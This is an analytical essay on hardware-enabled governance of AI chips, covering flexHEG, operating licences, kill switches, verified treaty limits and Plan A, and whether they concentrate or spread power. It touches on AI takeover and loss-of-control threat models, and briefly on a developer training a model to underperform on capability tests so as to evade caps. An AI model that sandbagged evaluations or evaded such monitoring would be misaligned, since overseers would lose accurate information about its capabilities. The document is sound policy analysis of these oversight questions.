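# Whether chip-level controls on AI reduce or increase the concentration of power

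## Chip-level controls and what counts as concentrated power

Chip-level controls are features of AI chips, or of the low-level code that runs on them, that report, restrict or stop computation. Researchers usually call them hardware-enabled mechanisms, and call their use in policy hardware-enabled governance. The most capable AI systems need many thousands of specialised chips, so rules enforced by the chips can reach the few organisations able to build such systems. Supporters expect the controls to reduce the concentration of power. They want rival states to use them to check each other's AI programmes, so that no state wins a race to dominance. Critics fear that the controls would concentrate power by giving whoever can authorise or stop the chips control over everyone's AI.

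A chip could be designed to run only while it holds an unexpired permission that two rival governments must both sign. As arms control, this gives each government a veto over the other's AI programme. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes such mutual vetoes among its options for preserving a balance of power between states. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly, but a state that has fallen behind could use it in bargaining to press the leader to slow down or share technology. The same permission also lets either government close the data centre of the company that owns the chip by declining to sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the proposal to which Aarne and Petrie's study belongs, says that its chips could stand in for a neutral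 inspector when rival states cannot agree on one, and also that whoever sets the rules on those chips could exert great power over their use at very little cost.

### Why chips offer a point of control

An AI system needs three technical inputs: data, algorithms, and processing capacity, or compute. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make them easier to govern. Large training runs are detectable because they occupy big data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep them from a particular buyer. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count both the chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few firms make them. *Hardware-Enabled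 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML among the suppliers of manufacturing equipment. Some steps in chip production depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, by the count that Sastry and colleagues cite.

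Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A control on them can therefore leave phones, laptops and most business computing unaffected.

Controls on data-centre chips would mostly govern the largest and most capable AI systems. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given level of performance each year, and some specialised systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than training it. Missing smaller systems is a serious gap if the worry is a terrorist with a small model, but probably a lesser one if the worry is a bid for dominance, which would likely need compute on the largest scale.

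### Signatures, attestation and firmware

Nearly all the proposed controls rest on digital signatures. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible.

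A chip can hold its own private key and use it to sign statements, called attestations, about its identity, its software or the work it has done. An outsider can check an attestation without visiting the data centre. Attestations can be trusted only while the key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it from the chip can forge them.

Chips also check signatures made by people. Firmware is the low-level code that controls how a device works, beneath the software its owner installs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two firmware features that many devices already have. Secure Boot lets a chip run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Rollback Protection blocks any version with a number below the one in the chip's secure memory, so an owner cannot go back to older firmware. Both are ordinary defences against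 hackers, but they also let the holder of the signing key, rather than the chip's owner, decide which firmware the chip will accept.

Here, a keyholder is any party whose signature can authorise, change or stop what chips do. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed that chips accept new firmware only if a minimum number of authorised parties sign it, which cryptographers call a "k of n" scheme. If five states each hold a key and the chip requires four signatures, no state can change the rules alone, and any two can block a change. The proposal also included a deadline, under which a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. With such a deadline, keyholders could stop the chips by blocking updates until the old firmware expired.

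### The flexHEG design

The most detailed public proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), combines these pieces by adding two things to an AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary processor with an open-source design that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, encrypt and sign them, and, if its makers configure it that way, block them. The second is a secure enclosure around both processors and their memory. In one version, a fine conducting mesh runs through the enclosure wall, and sensors measure its electrical resistance. If a drill or probe disturbs the mesh, the device wipes its secrets, including its signing key. Designers can also have it blow thousands of microscopic fuses, which permanently ruins the AI chip.

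How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne hold that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to support claims about past work, since inspectors would notice if an owner had broken into many devices. For a promise about future work, the device must disable itself before an owner who no longer cares about detection can break the enclosure and carry on computing.

Petrie and colleagues explain the checking in terms of receipts. During training, each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and attaches a signed record to it. The next processor adds its own count. Devices can trace the chain back to the random numbers from which training began, sum the operations, and publish a statement that the model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. An operator can also support a claim that a data centre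 hosted no secret training run, by showing that the receipts for all declared work and idle time add up to its full capacity. The method has a known weakness, which its designers regard as fixable: a developer might disguise extra computation as training data. It also covers only declared chips, which is why the proposals add chip registries and oversight of factories.

Few chip-level controls exist in finished form. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and hardware enforcement, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that development would take chip firms 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. Arguments about who would gain power from the controls are therefore mostly about proposed designs.

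### Four kinds of control

Location checks establish roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. This usually identifies the chip's country at best, though a nearby server can locate it much more precisely. An exporter could use the check to show that chips sold to one country have not been moved to another that is under an export ban.

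A verification-only control lets a chip's owner prove claims about how the chip was used, but it cannot stop the chip from running. For example, a laboratory might use one to prove to a foreign government that its newest model stayed under an agreed limit on training compute. If the laboratory breaks the limit or declines to prove that it complied, the chips keep working, and the government has to respond with diplomacy, sanctions or withdrawal from the deal.

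Under a ruleset, the chip itself enforces rules stored in its firmware, which only signed updates can change. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that blocks training any model above a certain size unless it has passed specified safety checks. A ruleset normally applies to every chip equally, so it is difficult to use against one company. The rules also can't depend on a computation's purpose, because the chip has no way to detect it. For example, searching for flaws in a computer system looks the same to the chip whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them.

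An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one stops or slows down. A government might renew a company's licences each month as long as the company passes its audits. Unlike a ruleset, a licence can single out one owner. The broader term "off-switch" covers any means by which someone other than the owner can stop a chip. According to Petrie and colleagues, expiry is the only reliable way to make an off-switch work remotely. The owner controls the cables into the data centre and could block a message telling the chips to stop, but blocking messages would not renew a licence.

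A change of settings can move a chip from one of these categories to another. A location check becomes an off-switch if the chip slows down outside its permitted region. Petrie and Aarne sketch firmware for existing chips that would need occasional authorisation to keep running. A regulator could grant this only after seeing evidence of compliance, so verification would carry a threat of shutdown. In gentler combinations, owners could bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed term, or a chip with an expired licence could fall back to baseline rules that permit work only in small clusters.

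### How centralisation entered the discussion

Concerns about centralised power emerged soon after the first detailed proposals for chip-level controls. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published a report that used the term "operating license", and the research organisation RAND described a similar mechanism as offline licensing. In February, Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, published a survey of the field. They listed remote enforcement through hardware among the options and centralisation of power among the risks. They warned that kill switches could be vulnerable to manipulation, that powerful companies could influence the regulator to serve their own interests, and that central authority had many times in history suppressed dissent or entrenched inequality.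 They disagreed about which mechanisms were desirable, and wrote that design details could determine whether a policy was beneficial or harmful on balance. Their proposed guardrails included excluding small-scale computing and adding legal safeguards such as judicial review.

The flexHEG interim report came out in August 2024. The idea for flexHEG originated with David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of research. An appendix to the report addressed the concern that governments could use flexHEG for surveillance and control. In response to this concern, Petrie and colleagues proposed the multi-party signatures described above, legal limits on what the rules could cover, and a permanent right to return to a minimal ruleset.

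By April 2025, in the three-part version, Petrie and colleagues had become less confident about one protection. Dalrymple originally envisioned that the chip's rules would limit all future rules, so that nobody could later add a kill switch or a duty to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues judged this most likely infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define "kill switch" in a formal language and write a layer of firmware that was correct from the start, since no one could ever amend it. It was also uncertain whether those with the power to set rules would agree to limit that power. The 2025 documents devote much more space to verification-only arrangements. They acknowledge that a global regime for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse", and Aarne and Petrie add a case in which one state secretly breaks the controls on its own chips while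 everyone else stays bound.

### Forms of concentrated power

Warnings about concentrated power do not always specify who would hold it or over whom. Power-concentration risk here means the chance that one person, group, company or state gains lasting control that others cannot check or reverse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, uses a broader category that includes both concentrated power and the unequal sharing of benefits. A firm that grows enormously rich while courts can still break it up would count under that category but not under the narrower definition. The narrower definition is consistent with *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which argues that concentration alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of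 correction would fail.

One state may gain such control over others. Aarne and Petrie describe a feedback loop in which a country with better AI uses it to speed up its AI research, so that its lead widens until rivals cannot catch up. The leader might even find ways around its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

A government may gain concentrated power over its own citizens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to surveillance and automated administration, and notes that both democracies and authoritarian states have been spending more on AI surveillance.

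AI companies already have some visible market power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses use through APIs. A large market share alone does not put a company beyond outside control, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the more serious possibility that a company could acquire state-level intelligence analysis and cyberweapons without the checks that bind a democratic state.

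Finally, a small group may seize a government. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, but advanced AI could do much of their work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased system and begin to use it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the AI systems that may one day run armed forces. These systems could be captured by foreign enemies, by employees of the firms that build them, or by leaders already in office who want to stay there (a self-coup).

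The distinction between these forms matters because one control can lower the risk of one and raise the risk of another. A treaty that gives two governments a veto over each other's chips may keep either from dominating the other, but it may also let each government shut off the chips its own companies and citizens use.

### What "net" requires

The net effect of chip-level controls is the change they make to power-concentration risk, compared with the world that would exist without them. In symbols, if P₁ is the probability of lasting, uncheckable control in a world with the controls and P₀ the probability in a world without them, then

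net effect = P₁ − P₀ = risk added − risk removed,

and a negative result favours the controls.

P₀, the risk without chip-level controls, is the main difficulty because nobody can observe it and it depends on which alternative world is assumed. In an invented example, the risk is 20% if states race without restraint, 12% if they restrain one another through inspections and licensed data centres, and 15% with chip-level controls. The controls then lower the risk by five percentage points compared with the first world but raise it by three compared with the second. Two people who agree on every fact about the hardware could therefore disagree about whether the controls reduce the risk, because they assume different alternatives.

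The literature uses both baselines. Sastry and colleagues (2024) started from a world in which control over computation was fairly widely distributed, even if chip production was not, so new central authority looked like an addition. Petrie and colleagues, in the interim report, supposed that governments alarmed about AI would intervene anyway, for instance by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and requiring those companies to monitor their customers. Compared with such interventions, a chip that checks rules locally and reports nothing may be the milder choice.

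The next step after setting the baseline is to list the risks that the controls would add and those they would remove. Added risks include misuse by keyholders, capture of the body that sets the rules, and theft or failure of the controls. Removed risks include any path to dominance that the controls would close, such as a secret training programme or a race that one side wins outright. Both lists should include only changes from the baseline. Petrie and colleagues rely on this principle when they argue that verification-only chips would give states no coercive power they lacked before. Benefits should be counted in the same way. Petrie and colleagues accept that if the main states trusted each other enough, simpler methods of verification might make flexHEG unnecessary, in which case the outcome could not be credited to the controls.

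Even complete lists of the forms of concentrated power would not show how to weigh them against each other. With a single probability, a company that cannot be dislodged from its market and a dictatorship that cannot be removed count as the same event, though few people would consider them equally bad. Anyone who adds up the forms has to judge how much worse one is than another and who bears the harm.

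People also disagree about whether a takeover by AI itself counts as concentration of power. Most of the definitions above assume that humans hold the power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats concentration as a matter of relations among people and institutions, which can change without any AI acting independently, and O'Gara and colleagues list loss of control over AI separately from power in the hands of a small number of people. The argument for counting a takeover is that it would fully meet the other conditions, because the control would last and nobody could check or reverse it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that several parties can lose control at the same time, and in a takeover every government, company and citizen would. Much of the support for chip-level controls comes from people who want to prevent that outcome. If a takeover counts as concentration, any protection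 the controls offer against it reduces the risk of concentration; otherwise, that protection is a separate benefit to weigh against any increase in the power of some people over others.

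## The case that chip-level controls spread power

Supporters of chip-level controls fear what will happen if companies race to build AI without restraint. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, explains this fear at length. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the nonprofit research group. He and his five co-authors think AI companies will probably build superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, within one to ten years, and they doubt that anyone would keep control of it. If the winning company did keep control, a tiny group of people, or a single person, would have the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Some of the things they could then do would amount to taking over the world.

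A company could also become dominant through the market. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some writing to *AI 2040*, describes this scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He imagines one firm dominating AI as Google dominates search, but also collecting the share of world income that now goes to workers. The firm's government might then merge with it, seize it or be taken over by it. Alexander thinks ordinary people would have little say in what came next in any of these cases.

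Both stories depend on a lead turning into control that rivals cannot undo, and leads in AI have been short so far. The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Supporters of the controls expect a six-month lead to matter far more once AI systems do most of the research on their successors, because progress would then accelerate. People who doubt that acceleration have much less reason to want the controls.

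### From distrust to verified limits

A state that fears losing the AI race has little reason to slow down unless its rivals do too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the scale of AI training, and makes verification a key part of the deal because the parties would not trust one another. Each side would have to know where the other's chips were and whether anyone was using them for a forbidden training run.

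According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), human inspectors could start checking the location of chips immediately, but only if the host let them into its data centres. Those buildings hold trained models, customers' data and perhaps intelligence work. Arms control negotiators faced a similar difficulty in early 1963, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections would have given real assurance, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty agreed later that year did not ban underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection.

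Attestation could let a laboratory prove that it had kept to a limit without letting inspectors in. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple point out that an outside evaluation can currently require a developer to hand over the model itself, which is its most valuable property. A chip could instead certify that the model had passed the test and reveal nothing more. Supporters argue that because compliance would then reveal so few secrets, rivals could agree to limits they would otherwise refuse, and none of them could pull ahead while those limits held.

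Chip-level controls would ease the conflict between assurance and secrecy, but probably not end it. War on the Rocks warns that each additional assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that better AI analysis lets inspectors infer more from what they see.

The tools are also unfinished. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres turn back on. Rivals might manage to check a near-total shutdown without chip-level controls, but few governments would sign up to one. The controls would help rivals check a limit that leaves most AI work running, which is much easier to accept but much harder to check from outside.

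### Balance-of-power guarantees and sovereignty guarantees

Verification is useful only if states have something worth promising. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no state may get too far ahead of the others in AI. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state may get far ahead, but it promises that its AI will not threaten other states' independence, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

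The most practical way to guarantee a balance of power is probably to cap what goes into AI development, such as model size, training data or total operations. Chips could verify such a cap and, if the parties wished, enforce it. The cap would stop one side from gaining an advantage by scaling up faster, but a state with more chips could still run more AI researchers on them and find better algorithms sooner. Unmonitored chips are another gap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every restriction on research inputs depends on verified accounts of how companies use their compute, because a cheat can do the prohibited work on any compute that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, would begin with company reports checked by third-party auditors.

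States could also cap the total data-centre compute each of them deploys. This would weaken the advantage from running more AI researchers, and Aarne and Petrie note that it would not need flexHEG, since tracking the chip supply chain would be enough. A cap on measured capabilities would address what states actually fear, but it needs tests that a developer cannot cheat, for example by training a model to underperform. Even with perfect tests, the state with more chips could run more copies of an equally capable model.

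Another possibility is to let progress continue and share the results. In principle, a chip could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with certain other states. That is hard to build without a trusted third party to act as a kind of escrow agent, so Aarne and Petrie think an ordinary political commitment is more likely, perhaps with payment at a market price. Chips would support such a commitment by letting the receiving state run the model privately on its own flexHEG devices. The developer could not withdraw the model, and the recipient could not extract its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or remove its safeguards.

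A mutual veto over operating licences would also count as a balance-of-power guarantee. A narrower veto, covering only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments, would be harder to implement. States could also move all frontier development into a joint international project and use chips to verify that nobody was running a rival one. Finally, they might limit the size of their armed forces, including drone fleets. This assumes that AI gives a military advantage only through new equipment, but better strategy, cyberattacks or very effective persuasion might not need any.

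Of the measures on this list, chip-level controls matter most for capping training and for sharing a model that its developer wants to protect. Governments could cap deployed compute or limit their drone fleets with other tools, and the joint project itself does not require special chips.

A sovereignty guarantee would require less of the leading state, which would keep its lead and its technology, but it would be difficult to verify. Some threats to a nuclear deterrent, such as advanced missile defence, are foreseeable, and a past treaty restricted missile defence systems without help from AI chips. To rule out unforeseen threats, inspectors might have to monitor a state's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie also consider a broader promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons, which would protect states without nuclear arms. They suggest that chips in a drone might attest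 that its software will not take part in attacks, though they rank this among their most speculative ideas. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, but lagging states have good reason to reject one. By the time a dangerous new technology appeared, a lagging state would also be far behind economically and have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to use their military and economic leverage early to push for a balance-of-power guarantee. The claim that chip-level controls spread power depends on that push succeeding. A sovereignty guarantee might preserve a last check on the leading state, at least for states with nuclear weapons, but it would let wealth and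 technology concentrate in one country.

### When rivals would keep an agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to answer critics who say that each side of an international AI agreement would be too tempted to cheat. In the model, two equal powers have already agreed to limits, and either can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side detects the breach, it abandons the limits too and both race.

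The model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and has three other quantities. U(W) is the value of winning the race, so U(W) = 2 would mean that a state values dominance twice as much as the agreement. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins the race if no catastrophe occurs. Losing the race and suffering the catastrophe are both worth 0. A state therefore has no reason to defect as long as

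U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1 as their main example. The first two terms multiply to 1.35, so cooperation holds if the defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 74%. If the other side detected the breach at once, that chance would be close to 50%, because two equal powers would start racing at nearly the same time, but slow detection raises it. In the model, chip-level controls lower the chance by shortening the time a cheat has to build a lead.

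Other values give very different limits. The table shows the highest chance of winning at which a potential defector would still keep the agreement.

| | U(W) = 1.5 | U(W) = 2 | U(W) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) = 10% | 74% | 56% | 37% |
| P(doom) = 20% | 83% | 63% | 42% |
| P(doom) = 40% | no limit | 83% | 56% |
| P(doom) = 70% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If the limit is below 50%, no verification system can make the agreement hold, because a state that cheated would have a 50% chance of winning even if the other side caught it immediately. If U(W) is 3, faster detection can make a difference only if both states put the risk of catastrophe above one third.

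Much of the argument therefore depends on the choice of 1.5. Aarne and Petrie present it as a compromise between a U(W) near 1, for states that care little about gains beyond what they already hold, and one between 2 and 10, for states that value territory and resources in proportion to their amount. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the survey answers took into account the possibility of international coordination and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war over AI. The model, though, depends on the governments' own estimates of P(doom).

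The paper contains an error about when detection stops mattering. It states that cooperation is stable at any value of P(W|D) once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). A defector's chance of winning can be at most 1, however, and setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal only when U(W) is 2. The paper's threshold is too high below that point (67% instead of 33% when U(W) is 1.5) and too low above it (33% instead of 67% when U(W) is 3). If U(W) is 3 and P(doom) is 40%, for example, the agreement is stable under the paper's rule, but a state with a 70% chance of winning could expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.26 from breaking it, compared with 1 from staying. The 74% result does not depend on the mistaken rule. However, a U(W) of 3 is well within the range that Aarne and Petrie give for states that value resources proportionally, so the error makes agreements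 among such states look safer than they are.

Some of the model's assumptions also favour cooperation. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, so losing is worth more than 0 and racing is less frightening. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the limit in their main example would fall from 74% to about 61%.

The assumption of two equal powers is harder to defend. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a state with a clear lead may not want to join, but suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still do so. With their main values, it would not, because staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. To join, the leader would have to put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% or more, or receive concessions that raised the agreement's value by 8%. An American government looking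 at a sixteenfold advantage in compute might put its chances of winning above 80%. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that if a large lead gives a durable advantage, the leader has no incentive to accept even monitoring, though the laggard has strong reason to want it.

The model also assumes that cooperation preserves the current balance and avoids the major risks, but a treaty guarantees neither. A state that expected its rival to grow faster under the treaty would value the agreement at less than 1, and at a value of 0.9 the limit falls to 67%. With three equal contenders, a defector with no head start would win only about a third of the time, so each has less reason to defect. But the agreement then has to satisfy whichever state values winning most or fears catastrophe least, and a country outside it could catch up while the members held back.

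Aarne and Petrie believe their general conclusion would survive a more realistic model, but the formula supports only the narrower claim that verification can sustain an agreement between rivals who are fairly evenly matched, already fear an uncontrolled race and do not value dominance too highly. Verification changes how long cheating can go undetected, which does little to persuade a government to cooperate if it thinks the race is safe or already won. For agreements that verification can sustain, Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only controls to be more stable than rulesets, since a state that catches its rival cheating can lift its own limits immediately.

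### Plan A

Unlike most proposals for verified limits, *AI 2040* describes what might happen after an agreement, year by year, under a policy package called Plan A. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, avoid an intelligence explosion, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments first have to find the chips. According to Alexander's summary of the scheme, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), they would jointly oversee the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips, then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. Each country would move its chips into licensed data centres, where the other's auditors could check the monitoring equipment.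 The AI Futures Project calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% and used them for a secret military project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Companies would keep training and selling AI inside the monitored data centres, under a limit on capability that both governments raised at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the limit at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend the following years learning how to make more powerful systems safe.

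A shared ceiling alone would not help firms far below it, so Plan A also requires companies to publish their research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, says frontier training centres would disclose their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques (methods for making AI pursue the aims people intend), among other things. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. With the published research, any company with enough compute could build a model comparable to the leader's. Plan A would also give middle powers (countries such as Britain, India or Japan, with real resources but less weight than the United States or China) a share of compute for joining, to widen the group that has enough.

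AI Futures Project writes that dozens of companies around the world would catch up to the frontier. The forecast for 2035 that Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten is more modest, with about ten companies in three to six countries having at least 25% as much compute as the leading one. Elsewhere in the post, he gives 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries, and contrasts this with a race among one or two countries with about three big laboratories each. If the leader had nine competitors, each with a quarter of its compute, it would hold about 31% of the group's total. That would be a competitive industry by most standards, but the plan's own designers made the forecast, and it assumes that governments carry out the plan.

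The United States and China might not agree. Alexander thinks China plausibly could, because it is currently losing and an enforced tie would suit it. By the logic of Aarne and Petrie's model, the United States would be harder to persuade. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their incentives.

Plan A spreads power mostly through publication and compute shares, which are terms of the treaty rather than features of the chips. Chip-level controls make those terms harder to evade. But a treaty could use the same tracking and ceiling without sharing anything, in which case the controls could protect a narrow group at the frontier instead of a broad one. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might pass only the restrictive parts.

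Open research may also weaken the controls over time. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. The critic wanted legal restrictions on sharing such research. Others replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that a discovery known only to the American and Chinese governments would let both run superintelligent AI in secret. Secrecy might therefore keep the dangerous method from most people but give two governments an enormous advantage. Publishing the method would avoid that, but more people could then evade the agreement.

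### Wider export of chips

Power might also spread if exporters became more willing to sell. Some governments restrict chip sales partly because they cannot control what happens to the chips afterwards. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in their Institute for Progress essay that governments must therefore choose between wide access, which makes misuse more likely, and tight restrictions, which can stifle innovation and "entrench power asymmetries". Hardware verification would ease this trade-off. An exporter could sell tamper-resistant chips with AI models that run only on such chips, and have some assurance that the models' safeguards would stay in place wherever the buyer used them. The exporter could also protect the models from theft.

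Ammann and Dalrymple compare chip-level controls to the odometer. Before cars had odometers, buyers were reluctant to buy used cars because they could not tell how far the cars had travelled. Odometers let honest sellers prove the mileage, and the market grew. Similarly, a buyer in a country that the exporter does not fully trust could prove that it was using its chips as agreed. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public research programme, costing about $30 million, to develop a prototype that industry could take over. They doubt that companies would build the technology quickly enough on their own, because public safety brings them too little profit.

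The argument depends on whether exporters would refuse to sell chips without the controls. If they would, conditional sales give the buyer computing power it would not have had. If they would have sold unrestricted chips anyway, the buyer only loses freedom. The present situation is in between. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced conditions on chipmakers in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. These conditions include checks on customers' identities and on the physical security of the chips. Better verification could replace some of this paperwork and might persuade governments to allow more sales, though nothing would oblige them to.

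Exporting chips to more countries would also not necessarily make those countries more independent. A country that imports chips with usage rules can use them in hospitals, companies and research, which is a real gain. But it gains power over its own AI only to the extent that the exporter cannot tighten those rules later. Wider export is therefore better evidence that the controls would spread access to AI than that they would spread power over it.

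### Whether the balance would include anyone else

Most of these proposals begin with an agreement between the United States and China, and critics can object that such an agreement would make the two countries' dominance permanent. They host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. In 2024 they together released 73 cutting-edge AI models, against 13 from everyone else. A guarantee that preserved the present balance would preserve those proportions too. Alexander's summary of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten strengthens the objection. He describes the other member states as observers without much of a vote, and calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that the plan does not strictly need.

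A country that has access to AI but no vote over that access can lose it suddenly. In 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, because of worries about domestic cybersecurity. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, points out that allied countries lost the model as a side effect, and that the US government had not seriously considered how this would affect them. The ban was temporary, but it explains why a middle power might want more than a promise of access.

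Plan A's members would have data centres on their own territory and published methods for training models in them, so a company in one of those countries could build its own system instead of renting one. Washington or Beijing could still halt the chips. Even so, middle powers would be better off than in a race that ended with one winner, and possibly better off than they are now. The European Council on Foreign Relations judges that catching up with the leaders is probably too expensive for any of them alone, so it wants them to pool their resources. The two-power objection is therefore strongest if middle powers could have caught up together and an agreement prevented it.

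An agreement could have more than two full members, with many states holding keys to a ruleset. Aarne and Petrie also suggest spreading chip production so that no bloc could make the chips alone. Even now, no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so the countries in that chain have something to withhold. Alexander is more skeptical, and describes the countries outside the United States and China that host the important firms as client states "kept on very short leashes". If those countries want a vote, they would do best to demand it before the agreement begins, for the same reason that a lagging great power should bargain early. Washington and Beijing would need their cooperation less once the chips were under control.

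## The case that chip-level controls let a few people switch off everyone else's AI

Plan A would eventually put software on data-centre AI chips that lets either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time. Scott Alexander, defending the plan in Astral Codex Ten, lists this software alongside factory inspections and secure buildings, and adds that cruder kill switches could serve until it is ready. Supporters see the power to halt chips as a way to make an agreement hold. Critics see it as the most dangerous item on the list, because it would let two governments, and perhaps a handful of officials within them, stop work that the rest of the world relies on.

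### From an off-switch to lasting control

Critics argue that an off-switch would create a new power. A government that objects to a foreign data centre can block further chip sales to it, but the chips already inside keep running. To stop them, it has to persuade the host government, sabotage the building or attack it. If the chips need operating licences to run, whoever holds the signing key can stop them by declining to sign new licences. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* gives an example of the intended use. Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a company in India, which later resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government then refuses to issue more licences, and the chips become useless. Either could disable the chips in the same way if the Indian company had kept them.

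A government already has some of this power within its own territory. The US government shut down Fable 5 in 2026 without any special hardware, and Alexander writes that it allowed the model back only after Anthropic, the developer, promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism. But that order worked because Anthropic is an American company and obeyed. An off-switch would also work on a company that refused, or one beyond the reach of American law. It would require only the people who sign the licences, whereas closing a defiant data centre normally takes judges, police and perhaps engineers at the power company, any of whom can refuse an unlawful order.

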